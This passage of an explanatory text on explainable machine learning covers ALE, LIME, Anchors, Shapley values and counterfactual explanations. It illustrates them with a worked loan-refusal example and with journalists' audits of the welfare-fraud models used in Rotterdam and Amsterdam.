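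Apley tested the method on 200 observations of two nearly equal features. With a decision tree, the ALE curves were close to the true effects, while partial dependence was badly wrong at low values. Apley then trained 50 neural networks on fresh data. The ALE curves were accurate every time, but the partial dependence curves were often too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also takes only two queries per person, however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points takes 50. This difference matters if the bank limits an auditor's queries.

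A drawback is that each stretch of the curve describes different people. Suppose the intervals for savings end at the applicants' own values of 2, 4, 8 and 10, so that each holds one person. Between 2 and 10 the curve rises by 4 points in Ana's interval, 23 in Dee's and 4 in Bo's, or 31 in total. If Dee had never missed a payment, the total would be only 16. The same change to Dee's record would lower the partial dependence result much less, from 23.5 to 19.75. Real intervals hold more people, but the curve still does not show what would happen to one person whose savings rose from 2 to 10. Like partial dependence, it is an average that can hide opposite effects. Apley doubts that a curve for a single feature means much when features are correlated and strongly change each other's effects.

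### Describing the model or describing the world

An accurate curve shows how the model behaves, for example that it subtracts 20 points for a missed payment when savings are low. To justify that penalty, the bank needs evidence that people with low savings who miss a payment are in fact much less likely to repay. The curve supports that claim only as far as the model has learned the true relationship.

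*What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2023), a thesis that includes joint work with Molnar and others, gives three reasons why a curve can differ from the truth. The learning method may be systematically wrong, for example because it fits straight lines to a curved relationship. A different training sample would have produced a different model. The analyst also averages over a limited number of people.

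An audit of the model that refused Ana needs to account only for the uncertainty that comes from measuring a limited number of people, because the bank used that model and no other. The analyst can estimate this uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the individual results by the square root of the number of people. If the four applicants were a random sample, the average drop of 12.5 points would have a standard error of about 4.3.

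Claims about the world also have to allow for the training sample. Freiesleben and co-authors recommend training the model about 15 times on different parts of the data and computing the curve each time. These parts overlap, so the curves resemble one another more than curves from fresh data would. The authors correct for this with

variance = (1/m + test size / training size) × variance among the m curves

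where m is the number of trained models. They checked the correction in 10,000 simulated repetitions, using intervals that should have contained the correct value 95% of the time. For partial dependence with random forests and 1,000 observations, the uncorrected intervals contained it 38% of the time and the corrected ones 86%. For permutation importance with linear models, the figures were only 25% and 68%. Even corrected intervals can therefore be too narrow, and they do not cover systematic error in the learning method. The correction is available in *xplainfi* (2026), an R package whose documentation warns that uncorrected intervals are not valid for inference.

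Analysts also disagree about whether to compute curves on the model's training data or on data held back from training. In *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that using the training data introduced hardly any bias, and that having fewer observations did more harm. In one test with an overfitted model and 1,250 observations, holding back a fifth of the data for the curves, rather than using all of it, raised the variance of a partial dependence curve by about 30% and more than quadrupled that of an ALE curve. This finding does not extend to permutation importance, which measures prediction error and therefore needs data the model has not seen.

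### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a model built with help from the consultancy Accenture to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. According to Braun, Constantaras and colleagues in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, the model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city ranked about 30,000 recipients by score and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Some investigations involved home visits, and small errors led to benefit cuts or demands for repayment.

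The city suspended the model in 2021. It told the journalists that its own tests had found bias it could not remove. According to the WIRED story, as carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government-backed auditors had also criticised the system because people could not tell whether it had flagged them.

The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their investigation in March 2023. Lighthouse Reports (2023) had sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, and only Rotterdam handed over a working model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found the training records, without names, in the source code of the chart file.

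Because they had the model and the data, they could run as many queries as they liked. To test the effect of gender, they made one copy of the data in which everyone was a man and another in which everyone was a woman, and scored both. This is partial dependence for a feature with two values. They also compared each person's two scores, as ICE curves do, and counted how many people in each copy exceeded the threshold for the riskiest tenth. Separately, they compared the real men and women in the data.

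The two comparisons gave different results. Women's real scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, on a scale from 0 to 1. When only gender changed, the gap grew to almost 0.02 and women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged, so other characteristics had partly masked the effect of gender. Parents, however, were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor fell to 1.09 when everyone was made a parent of one child. Most of the difference came from characteristics that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

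Language had a larger effect. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch, which matters because language is a proxy for ethnic origin. The journalists also changed several features together. When they gave everyone the features of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone those of a single Dutch man.

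Braun and colleagues also had to avoid impossible combinations of values. For example, someone recorded as childless cannot have two children, so they changed such variables together. They found more than 130 rules of this kind in the city's code and data. Some unlikely combinations remained, such as people over 60 with a young child. The team repeated the tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones and got mostly similar results.

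Age was by far the most important variable in the city's own evaluation, and the model gave younger people higher scores. The training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. The finding that the model penalised youth is reliable, but the penalty was based on very little evidence about young people.

The journalists did not have the records of who had committed fraud, so they could show that the model treated groups differently, but not whether it was wrong more often about some groups than others. They also obtained the city's figures on overall accuracy, which showed that the model found fraud only 50% more often than random selection would. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called this "essentially random guessing".

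Rotterdam accepted the overall findings of bias and said it had reached similar conclusions. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending the model. It now considered the language variables an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. It said it was working on a more transparent replacement, but declined to share details.

### A later audit in Amsterdam

In Amsterdam, journalists were able to test aspects of a welfare fraud model that they could not test in Rotterdam. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the Amsterdam model, which used 15 features, none of them gender or ethnicity, and was of a type designed to be readable. The city could not legally release applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. The journalists had to trust these figures, and the city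 could not fully reproduce some of its own results.

The totals included how often the model was wrong about each group. The first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, however, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, and gave some training cases more weight than others to do this. On past applications, most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationals disappeared.

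The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. Amsterdam shelved the project that November.

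## Attributing one decision to its inputs

Ana wants to know how much each item in her file contributed to her 18 points, which she can't learn from averages like those from Rotterdam and Amsterdam. An attribution gives her one number per feature. If the bank's model only added up its features, anyone with the formula could read these numbers off it. But the penalty for a missed payment depends on savings, so whoever computes an attribution has to decide how to divide points that two features produce together. They also have to decide what to compare Ana with.

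### Fitting a line close to one case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", relies on the idea that even a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. An analyst makes many altered copies of Ana's application, runs the bank's model on each, and gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The analyst then fits a simple formula to the results, and its coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues write the aim as

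explanation = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, g is a candidate formula and π is the weight of each copy. L measures how badly g imitates f on the copies:

L(f, g, π) = sum over copies z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

π(z) = exp(−d² / σ²)

Here d is the distance between a copy and the original application, and σ is a width the analyst chooses. A copy at distance σ gets 37% of the original's weight, and a copy at distance 2σ gets less than 2%.

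Ω(g) penalizes complexity, which keeps the explanation short. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for formulas with at most K features and to infinity for longer ones. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they choose features with Lasso, a type of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, a laptop needed less than three seconds to explain one output of a forest of 1,000 decision trees.

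The copies can use simpler features than the model does. The analyst removes words from a text or greys out patches of a photograph. The choice of features limits what an explanation can reveal. For example, greying out patches will never show that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone.

Suppose an analyst makes copies of Ana's record that differ only in savings, then fits a line to their scores, weighting all copies equally. With savings of 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5 thousand euros, the copies score 16, 17, 18 and 19, and the line rises by 2 points per thousand euros. With savings of 3, 4 and 5 thousand, they score 16, 18 and 35, and the line rises by 9.5 points per thousand. The second line is steeper because its copies include the jump at 5 thousand, where the penalty drops from 20 to 5.

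Changing the width has the same effect even when the queries stay the same. The table shows the slope for savings of 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5.

| Width σ, in thousands of euros | Points per thousand euros of savings |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 6.9 |
| Equal weights | 8.0 |

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting, with each explanation, how well the formula fits the copies. That would expose the poor fit of the steeper lines, but it would not help Ana much. The line with slope 2 fits its neighbourhood perfectly but leaves out the most important fact about her savings: one thousand euros more would raise her score by 17 points. If the bank's model returned only "approve" or "refuse", it would refuse every copy in the table and the line would be flat.

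Nobody has found a general rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) argues that it should be small where a model is highly non-linear, but that choosing a reasonable value is difficult or impossible when the model's behaviour is unclear. That is the usual situation with a black box. *Regional Explanations* (2026) adds that jumps are common in tables with categories such as "missed payment: yes or no", where the meaning of a linear approximation is unclear.

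Several LIME variants choose the neighbourhood differently. According to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), OptiLIME searches for a width that gives both a good fit and stable results, while DLIME replaces random copies with clusters of real training records. This removes the variation between runs that random copies cause. The bank cannot use either variant to find out whether Ana cares about the next 500 euros or the next 5,000. A LIME explanation is therefore incomplete unless it includes the range of inputs and the width used to produce it.

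### Rules that guarantee an outcome

LIME's inventors later addressed the problem that people can't tell where a LIME explanation stops applying. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, replaced the fitted formula with an if-then rule. An anchor is a rule that the case satisfies and that almost always leads to the same decision, whatever the values of the other features. They judge a rule A by two quantities:

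precision(A) = probability that the model decides z as it decided the case, for copies z that satisfy A

coverage(A) = probability that a copy z satisfies A

A rule's precision has to reach a threshold, which was 95% in the experiments. Among the rules that reach it, the method selects the one with the highest coverage, because people can apply that rule to the most cases.

For Ana, the conditions "missed payment, savings below 5 and income below 50" guarantee refusal. Anyone who meets them scores less than 50 + 10 − 20 = 40. The rule's precision is 100% for any population, and its coverage among the four applicants is 25%, because only Ana satisfies it. Unlike a LIME coefficient, the rule specifies exactly which applicants it applies to, but it does not show how many points Ana lost for each feature.

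Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It uses most of its queries to test the most promising candidates and stops once a rule very probably meets the threshold. It judges rules by testing copies, so the result depends on which copies it uses. Suppose the analyst tests the shorter rule "missed payment and savings below 5" by giving Ana each of the four applicants' incomes. None of these copies scores above 38, so the shorter rule also appears to have a precision of 100%, even though the bank would approve Ana with an income of 52.

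A decision can have several anchors. "Income of at most 30 and savings of at most 4" also guarantees refusal, since the score cannot exceed 38 even without a missed payment. A bank could truthfully give Ana this rule without mentioning the missed payment, even though it lowered her score by 20 points.

On loan data from the website Lending Club, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a credit score of 649 or less was enough for their model to predict a bad loan. For scores between 649 and 699, one anchor for a good loan also required an amount between $5,400 and $10,000. In their model of reoffending, one anchor predicted re-arrest for unmarried black men with one to five prior offences whose crime was not against property. They concluded that using the model for bail decisions would be unfair. An anchor like this could support a complaint, because it includes a protected characteristic among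 the conditions that settled the outcome.

The Alan Turing Institute lists several drawbacks of anchors. The analyst has to divide continuous features into ranges, the search takes many queries, and it may find no rule if the threshold is too strict. The choice of ranges matters for Ana because the penalty changes at savings of 5. If the analyst had divided savings at 6, the rule would cover an applicant with an income of 40, savings of 5.5 and a missed payment, whom the bank would approve with 46 points.

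### Dividing the gap between two applicants

Shapley values divide a difference in score among the features that produce it. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way for players in a cooperative game to share their joint earnings. To explain a model, analysts treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. They also need a reference case, such as Bo, whose score of 60 is 42 points higher than Ana's.

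An analyst can turn Bo's application into Ana's by replacing one value at a time. With three features, this takes eight combinations.

| Values taken from Ana | Income | Savings | Missed payment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bo's application) | 40 | 10 | no | 60 |
| Income | 30 | 10 | no | 50 |
| Savings | 40 | 4 | no | 48 |
| Missed payment | 40 | 10 | yes | 55 |
| Income and savings | 30 | 4 | no | 38 |
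| Income and missed payment | 30 | 10 | yes | 45 |
| Savings and missed payment | 40 | 4 | yes | 28 |
| All three (Ana's application) | 30 | 4 | yes | 18 |

Replacing Bo's income with Ana's always lowers the score by 10 points. The effect of replacing Bo's savings with Ana's depends on the order. It lowers the score by 12 points before the missed payment is added (60 to 48, or 50 to 38) and by 27 points afterward (55 to 28, or 45 to 18). Similarly, adding the missed payment lowers the score by 5 points while Bo's savings are still in the application and by 20 points once Ana's have replaced them.

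A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. Savings come before the missed payment in three of the six orders and after it in the other three. The shares are therefore −10 for income, (−12 − 27) / 2 = −19.5 for savings, and (−5 − 20) / 2 = −12.5 for the missed payment. They sum to −42, the gap between 18 and 60. Averaging splits the 15 extra penalty points, which arise only when low savings and a missed payment occur together, equally between those two features.

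The general formula for n features is

share of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where s is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the features in S have Ana's values and the others have the reference values. The factor in front is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when S contains one.

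Shapley showed that this is the only rule with the following properties, which mathematicians call axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole difference, here −42.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every combination receive equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output receives zero.
- Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those models.

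Other researchers had already used Shapley values to explain models when Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP. They based it on a slightly different list of properties. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before to every combination of other features. They showed that the Shapley value is the only attribution that adds up to the output and satisfies the other properties.

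### The choice of reference case

The uniqueness proof applies only after the analyst has chosen a reference case. If they compare Ana with Cem or Dee instead of Bo, the same formula gives very different results.

| Reference | Income | Savings | Missed payment | Gap to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo | −10 | −19.5 | −12.5 | 18 − 60 = −42 |
| Cem | −20 | +4 | −20 | 18 − 54 = −36 |
| Dee | −5 | −23 | 0 | 18 − 46 = −28 |
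| Average over all four applicants | −8.75 | −9.63 | −8.13 | 18 − 44.5 = −26.5 |

Ana has twice Cem's savings, so her savings count in her favour when Cem is the reference. When Dee is the reference, the missed payment gets a share of zero because Dee missed one too, and savings get the whole difference in the penalty. A bank that wanted to draw attention away from the missed payment could compare Ana with Dee, and its arithmetic would still be correct.

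The factor-by-factor comparison with Dee, which the commentary on Regulation B allows, attributed 15 points to the missed payment and 8 to savings. The Shapley calculation attributes those 15 points to savings instead, because changing savings alone would produce them. Two people who agree on the reference case can therefore still disagree about the main reason for the decision.

Analysts rarely compare a case with a single person. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) describes the usual reference as the model's average output over a background group. This avoids picking one individual, but someone still has to choose the group. Ana would get a different explanation depending on whether the group was all applicants, approved applicants or applicants just above the pass mark. She can judge the numbers only if the bank tells her which group it used, and preferably why.

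### Estimating Shapley values with fewer queries

The number of combinations doubles with each additional feature, so the 15 features of the Amsterdam model would give 32,768 combinations, and 30 features would give more than a billion. An analyst who uses a background group also has to query the model for each combination once per person in the group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast for every model as the number of features grows.

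Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic solution, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression similar to LIME's. For each combination, the analyst records a 1 for every feature with Ana's value and a 0 for every feature with the reference value. The analyst then fits the formula

score ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

where the z's are the ones and zeros and the φ's are the attributions. The difference from LIME lies in the weights. Instead of choosing a width, Lundberg and Lee derived the weight that makes the regression return exact Shapley values when it includes every combination:

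weight = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

Here s is the number of features with Ana's values, and C(n, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or n, so the formula has to match the reference score and Ana's score exactly. Among the other combinations, those with very few or nearly all of Ana's values get the most weight. With ten features, a combination with one of Ana's values gets 70 times the weight of a combination with five.

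*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) tested whether LIME's usual weights would work as well and found that they divide non-linear effects among the features quite differently.

In the comparison with Bo, the six mixed combinations each have a weight of 1/3, and the regression returns −10, −19.5 and −12.5. The resulting formula is off by 7.5 points for four of the six combinations, because no sum of separate shares can reproduce a penalty that depends on savings. For example, for an applicant with Ana's income and missed payment but Bo's savings, the formula predicts 37.5 points, while the bank's model gives 45 and approves the loan. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) criticises analysts for rarely checking whether an additive formula suits the model, and proposes a non-linear variant.

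When there are too many combinations, Kernel SHAP samples them. According to *RelShap* (2026), it includes all combinations of a given size as long as the sampling budget allows. The budget can be small; *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used 200 samples per case. Each query helps estimate every feature's share, so Kernel SHAP needs fewer queries than estimating the shares one by one from random orders. *PolySHAP* (2026) reports more accurate estimates after adding terms to the regression for features that act together. More queries or better sampling reduce the estimation error but cannot correct a poor choice of reference group.

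### Filling in the missing features

Even after choosing a group, the analyst has to decide what "absent" means for a feature whose value from Ana is not in the combination. There are two common answers:

marginal: v(S) = average output when the other features take the values of everyone in the group

conditional: v(S) = average output over people who share Ana's values for the features in S

The marginal version mixes Ana's values with other people's, even if no real person has that combination, which is the same problem partial dependence has. The conditional version avoids this but measures something else, because it includes what Ana's known values suggest about her unknown ones. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes the choice as one between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data".

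The average row in the table above uses the marginal version. With the conditional version, the shares become about −11.2 for income, −11.2 for savings and −4.2 for the missed payment. Income and savings have equal shares because each identifies Ana uniquely among the four applicants, so either one is enough to determine her score. A real bank would have more applicants to compare, but with many features, few or none would match a given applicant. The bank would therefore have to estimate the conditional averages with additional models, which may have errors of their own.

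Suppose the bank's file also lists each applicant's district, which the formula does not use. Ana and Cem live in one district, and Bo and Dee live in the other. Ana's district gets a marginal share of zero but a conditional share of about −3.3, because people in her district have lower scores on average. The −3.3 is wrong as an explanation of how the bank calculated Ana's score, but an auditor looking for indirect discrimination might use it as a sign that refusal rates differ between the districts.

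*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls this choice a "catch-22" and shows that conditional shares also depend on how many columns contain the same information. If the bank's data listed Ana's savings a second time in dollars, the conditional share of her income would shrink from −11.2 to −7.8, and the two savings columns together would get −15.6, even though the scores would stay the same. Two auditors could likewise reach different conclusions about the same model if they differed in how they treated a sensitive feature and its perfect proxy.

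Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but simplified them for Kernel SHAP by assuming that features are independent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that Kernel SHAP therefore uses marginal averages by default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that the most common software does the same, and that supporters defend this on causal grounds, since setting a feature to a value differs from observing that someone has it. The marginal version is better for Ana's complaint to the bank because it cannot assign points to data that the model never used.

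### Whether Shapley values answer a clear question

Kumar and colleagues also raise objections to Shapley values that would hold even if all features were independent. They note that the shares explain why the output is f(x) rather than the average output, E(f(x)). That average may not be anyone's actual output. For the four applicants it is 44.5, and none of them has that score. Ana asked why the bank refused her rather than approving her, so the number that matters to her is 40.

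Merrick and Taly propose using a real person as the reference, which gives a more natural question, such as why Ana scored 18 when Bo scored 60. Kumar and colleagues point out that each share is still an average over many comparisons. Ana's savings have a share of −19.5 in the comparison with Bo, yet replacing her savings with his changes the score by either 12 or 27 points, never by 19.5. If Ana had Bo's savings, she would score 45 and the bank would approve her, but adding 19.5 to her score suggests 37.5 and a refusal.

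"Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures" attributes part of the problem with these explanations to the additivity axiom. The axiom is needed to make the Shapley value unique, but the paper finds no clear reason why it should hold for explanations of models that are not sums. One of its examples is a model that multiplies independent features, each with an average of zero. Every feature then receives an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If two such features have the values 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each gets 50.

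In another example, a model has a single feature x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and its output is 2 − (x − 1)². Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible output, 2. The average output is 0, so the feature's share is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's output, but they might conclude from the positive share that a higher x would help. Because a share describes a difference from the reference, it is a poor guide to what someone should do next.

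The objection is much weaker for additive models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the marginal share in a linear model as the feature's coefficient multiplied by its distance from the average, which is easy to understand. Ana's comparison with Cem is just as simple. Both have savings below 5, so they face the same penalty for a missed payment, and each share equals the effect of changing that feature alone. Kumar and colleagues themselves accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation. The bank could check whether Ana's case is such a setting by reporting each feature's smallest and largest effects along with the average. Savings would then range from −12 to −27 in the comparison with Bo, and income would be −10 throughout.

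### Irrelevant features with high shares

Marques-Silva and Huang make the stronger claim that exact Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order. They judge the order by a definition of relevance from logic. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. These sets resemble anchors, but their precision must be 100% over all possible inputs.

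By this standard, Ana's missed payment is irrelevant to her refusal. Her income of 30 and savings of 4 guarantee refusal, since she would score only 38 even without the penalty, and no other minimal set exists. If the analyst computes Shapley values for the decision itself, with 1 for approval, 0 for refusal and Bo as the reference, the shares are −1/6 for income, −2/3 for savings and −1/6 for the missed payment. The missed payment gets the same share as income, which is relevant, because the calculation includes an applicant with Bo's income and Ana's savings, for whom the missed payment does decide the outcome (48 points without it, 28 with it).

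Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, constructed a worse case with four yes/no features. Three of them together guaranteed the decision and the fourth was irrelevant, yet the irrelevant feature had a Shapley value of 0.17 and the other three each had −0.12. They then checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four such features and found that in 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input.

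That figure makes the problem look more common than it is. Counted by input, it occurred in about 10% of cases, and an irrelevant feature ranked above all others in only 0.16%. The experiment also covered all the possible functions, with every input equally likely, rather than models trained on data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur with any number of yes/no features, but does not establish how often they occur in practice.

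The revised article, *Explainability is Not a Game*, uses the example of an invented college that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student will take up. The prediction is always 1 for honours students, and for other students it depends on their field of study and whether they come from a city. For an urban honours student in the sciences, honours status alone guarantees the prediction, but its Shapley value is 0, while field of study gets −0.5 and urban background about 0.08. If the predictions for some arts students without honours change from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, honours status ranks first, even though the predictions for honours students stay the same.

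The zero in this example is an average of opposite effects. Learning that someone is an honours student lowers the expected prediction from about 1.4 to 1, but if the analyst already knows that the student is in the sciences, the same information raises it from 0.5 to 1. These effects cancel out, much as opposite individual curves produce a flat partial dependence plot. The zero therefore does not mean that honours status did not matter.

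Supporters of Shapley values can reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that a zero for the decisive feature is misleading under any sensible interpretation. Ana's case gives the supporters a better argument. Her missed payment made no difference to the refusal, but it lowered her score by 20 points. She has good reason to want to know about that reduction, and a measure that always gave irrelevant features zero would not show it.

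In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) present a continuous model with two numerical features, in response to the possible objection that the counterexamples are artificial, with a few categories and abrupt jumps. In the case they explain, fixing one feature guarantees an output of 1 whatever the other feature's value, yet the fixed feature has a Shapley value of 0 and the other has 0.5. They also quote defenders who point to SHAP's role in scientific discoveries and to the original paper's more than 34,000 citations by May 2025, and respond that popularity does not establish rigour. Even if SHAP gives useful results in science, where researchers can test a suggestion by experiment, that would not show that a rejected applicant has received the right reasons.

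In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) no longer reject Shapley's rule itself. They blame the use of average outputs for v(S), and consider single reference cases inadequate too. Their version uses no reference case. It sets v(S) to 1 if Ana's values for the features in S guarantee an outcome sufficiently similar to hers, and to 0 otherwise. For Ana's refusal, only sets that contain both income and savings have a value of 1, so income and savings each get a share of 1/2 and the missed payment gets 0.

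Létoffé and colleagues compared a tool based on this idea, nuSHAP, with SHAP on 11 datasets. They scored the agreement between the two tools' rankings of the top features from 0 to 1. They concluded that there was essentially no correlation, but their averages are more mixed. When they ranked features by the original SHAP scores, average agreement was 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers and 0.00 on images of handwritten digits. Because the two tools use different definitions, we cannot tell from low agreement which one is right.

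For a complex black box, nuSHAP checks guarantees only on a sample of inputs, so its results also depend on which cases the analyst includes. If the sample contained only the four applicants, Ana's savings of 4 alone would seem to guarantee refusal, because nobody else has that amount. A larger sample would correct this mistake but would still give the missed payment a share of zero. A bank that sent Ana only these shares would probably not meet the European court's standard, because she would not learn that the bank had used the missed payment or how it had done so.

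## Finding a change that would reverse the decision

An attribution divides up the points Ana lost. It doesn't show what would have got her the loan, which takes a search to find. In the comparison with Bo, the missed payment ranked second and income last, yet an income of 52 would reverse the decision by itself, while removing the missed payment would not. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, note that changing the most important feature may not be enough to change an outcome, and that people may be unable to change that feature.

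### What the search minimises

The aim is to find an altered application that the model approves and that differs as little as possible from the real one. Wachter and colleagues write this as

counterfactual = the x′ that minimises λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

where x is Ana's application, x′ is an altered version, f is the bank's model and y′ is the score she needs, 40. The first term grows as the altered application's score moves away from 40. The second term, d, is the distance between the altered application and the real one. The weight λ sets how much a wrong score counts compared with a change to the application.

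For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x′ₖ − xₖ| / MADₖ

MAD stands for median absolute deviation. To calculate it, the analyst finds the median value of a feature, measures how far each person's value is from it, and takes the median of those distances. Dividing each change by the feature's MAD puts different features on a common scale, so a change counts for less if the feature varies a lot among people. Suppose the MAD in the bank's records is 10 for income and 7 for savings. The missed payment is a category, so removing it counts as 1, as Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category.

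| Change to Ana's application | Score | Outcome | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from 4 to 7.5 | 40 | approval | 3.5/7 = 0.50 |
| Savings to 5 and income to 35 | 40 | approval | 1/7 + 5/10 = 0.64 |
| Missed payment removed | 38 | refusal | 1.00 |
| Missed payment removed and savings to 5 | 40 | approval | 1 + 1/7 = 1.14 |
| Income from 30 to 52 | 40 | approval | 22/10 = 2.20 |

The closest counterfactual is savings of 7.5. Whether the search finds it depends on λ. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time until the score is close enough to the target. For Ana, the application with the lowest total changes only her savings at each of these weights:

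| λ | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.01 | 5.71 | 36.4 |
| 0.1 | 7.32 | 39.6 |
| 1 | 7.48 | 39.96 |

At the smallest weight, every change adds more to the loss than it removes, so the application stays as it is. At larger weights the score approaches 40 but stays just below it, and the bank refuses an application that scores 39.96. An analyst can solve this by aiming slightly above the pass mark. Mothilal and colleagues instead use a penalty that falls to zero once the output is safely past the threshold. Their penalty also avoids treating a score of 46 as harshly as a score of 34, which the squared term does.

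A search that moves in small steps can also get stuck. When λ is 0.001, the best application has savings of 5, where the penalty for the missed payment drops. A search that starts from Ana's real savings never reaches that point, because each small increase before it adds more to the distance than it subtracts from the first term. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals.

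### Choices that change the answer

Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance matters, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They asked what each student would have needed for an average prediction. With plain squared differences, the search mainly changed the grade averages, because these span a much smaller range than the exam scores. One student with a grade average of 2.7 would have needed an impossible 8.4. With the MAD-weighted distance, the same student would have needed to raise the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9, with the same grade average.

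Squared differences also tend to spread a change over many features, because the squares of two small changes add up to less than the square of one large change. If the bank squared Ana's scaled differences, the closest counterfactual would be an income of 32.4 and savings of 6.3. Absolute differences put the whole change into her savings, which makes the explanation shorter. An analyst can also count only how many features change, but then changing her savings to 7.5 would tie with changing her income to 52.

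Some features can't change, or can change in only one direction. In the law school example, the first searches gave race values such as 0.3 and −1, although the data contained only 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search with race fixed at 0 and again at 1, and kept whichever result was closer to the student's actual data. Every counterfactual for a black student now changed the student's race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though they came from the same model. So a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect on the prediction.

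Whether to exclude unchangeable features depends on what the explanation is for. A counterfactual that removes Ana's missed payment is useless as recourse, but it could point her to an error in her file. Wachter and colleagues consider checking data this way an important use of counterfactuals. In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), Karimi, Barthe and colleagues found that excluding a feature can also reveal how much a model relies on it. For a random forest trained on US census data, the closest counterfactual changed the person's age in 20.4% of cases, sometimes to a lower one. When the researchers held age fixed for these people, the distance to the closest counterfactual doubled on average.

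A counterfactual can also describe an applicant unlike anyone in the data. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) object to such counterfactuals because nobody may ever have reached that position, and because models tend to be less reliable where their training data has few cases. The safest choice is a real approved applicant. The closest to Ana is Dee, with an income of 35 and savings of 8, at a distance of 1.07, about twice that of the smallest change. Dee scores 46, which is more than Ana needs.

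Finally, the bank has to decide how many counterfactuals to give. Even if the missed payment stays on file, Ana has infinitely many valid ones, because any combination of income and savings works if savings are at least 5 and income plus twice the savings is at least 45. Most of these add nothing useful for someone who already knows about savings of 7.5, so a good set has to contain counterfactuals that differ substantially from each other.

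Mothilal and colleagues build this into their method, DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals at once:

the set that minimises average miss + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

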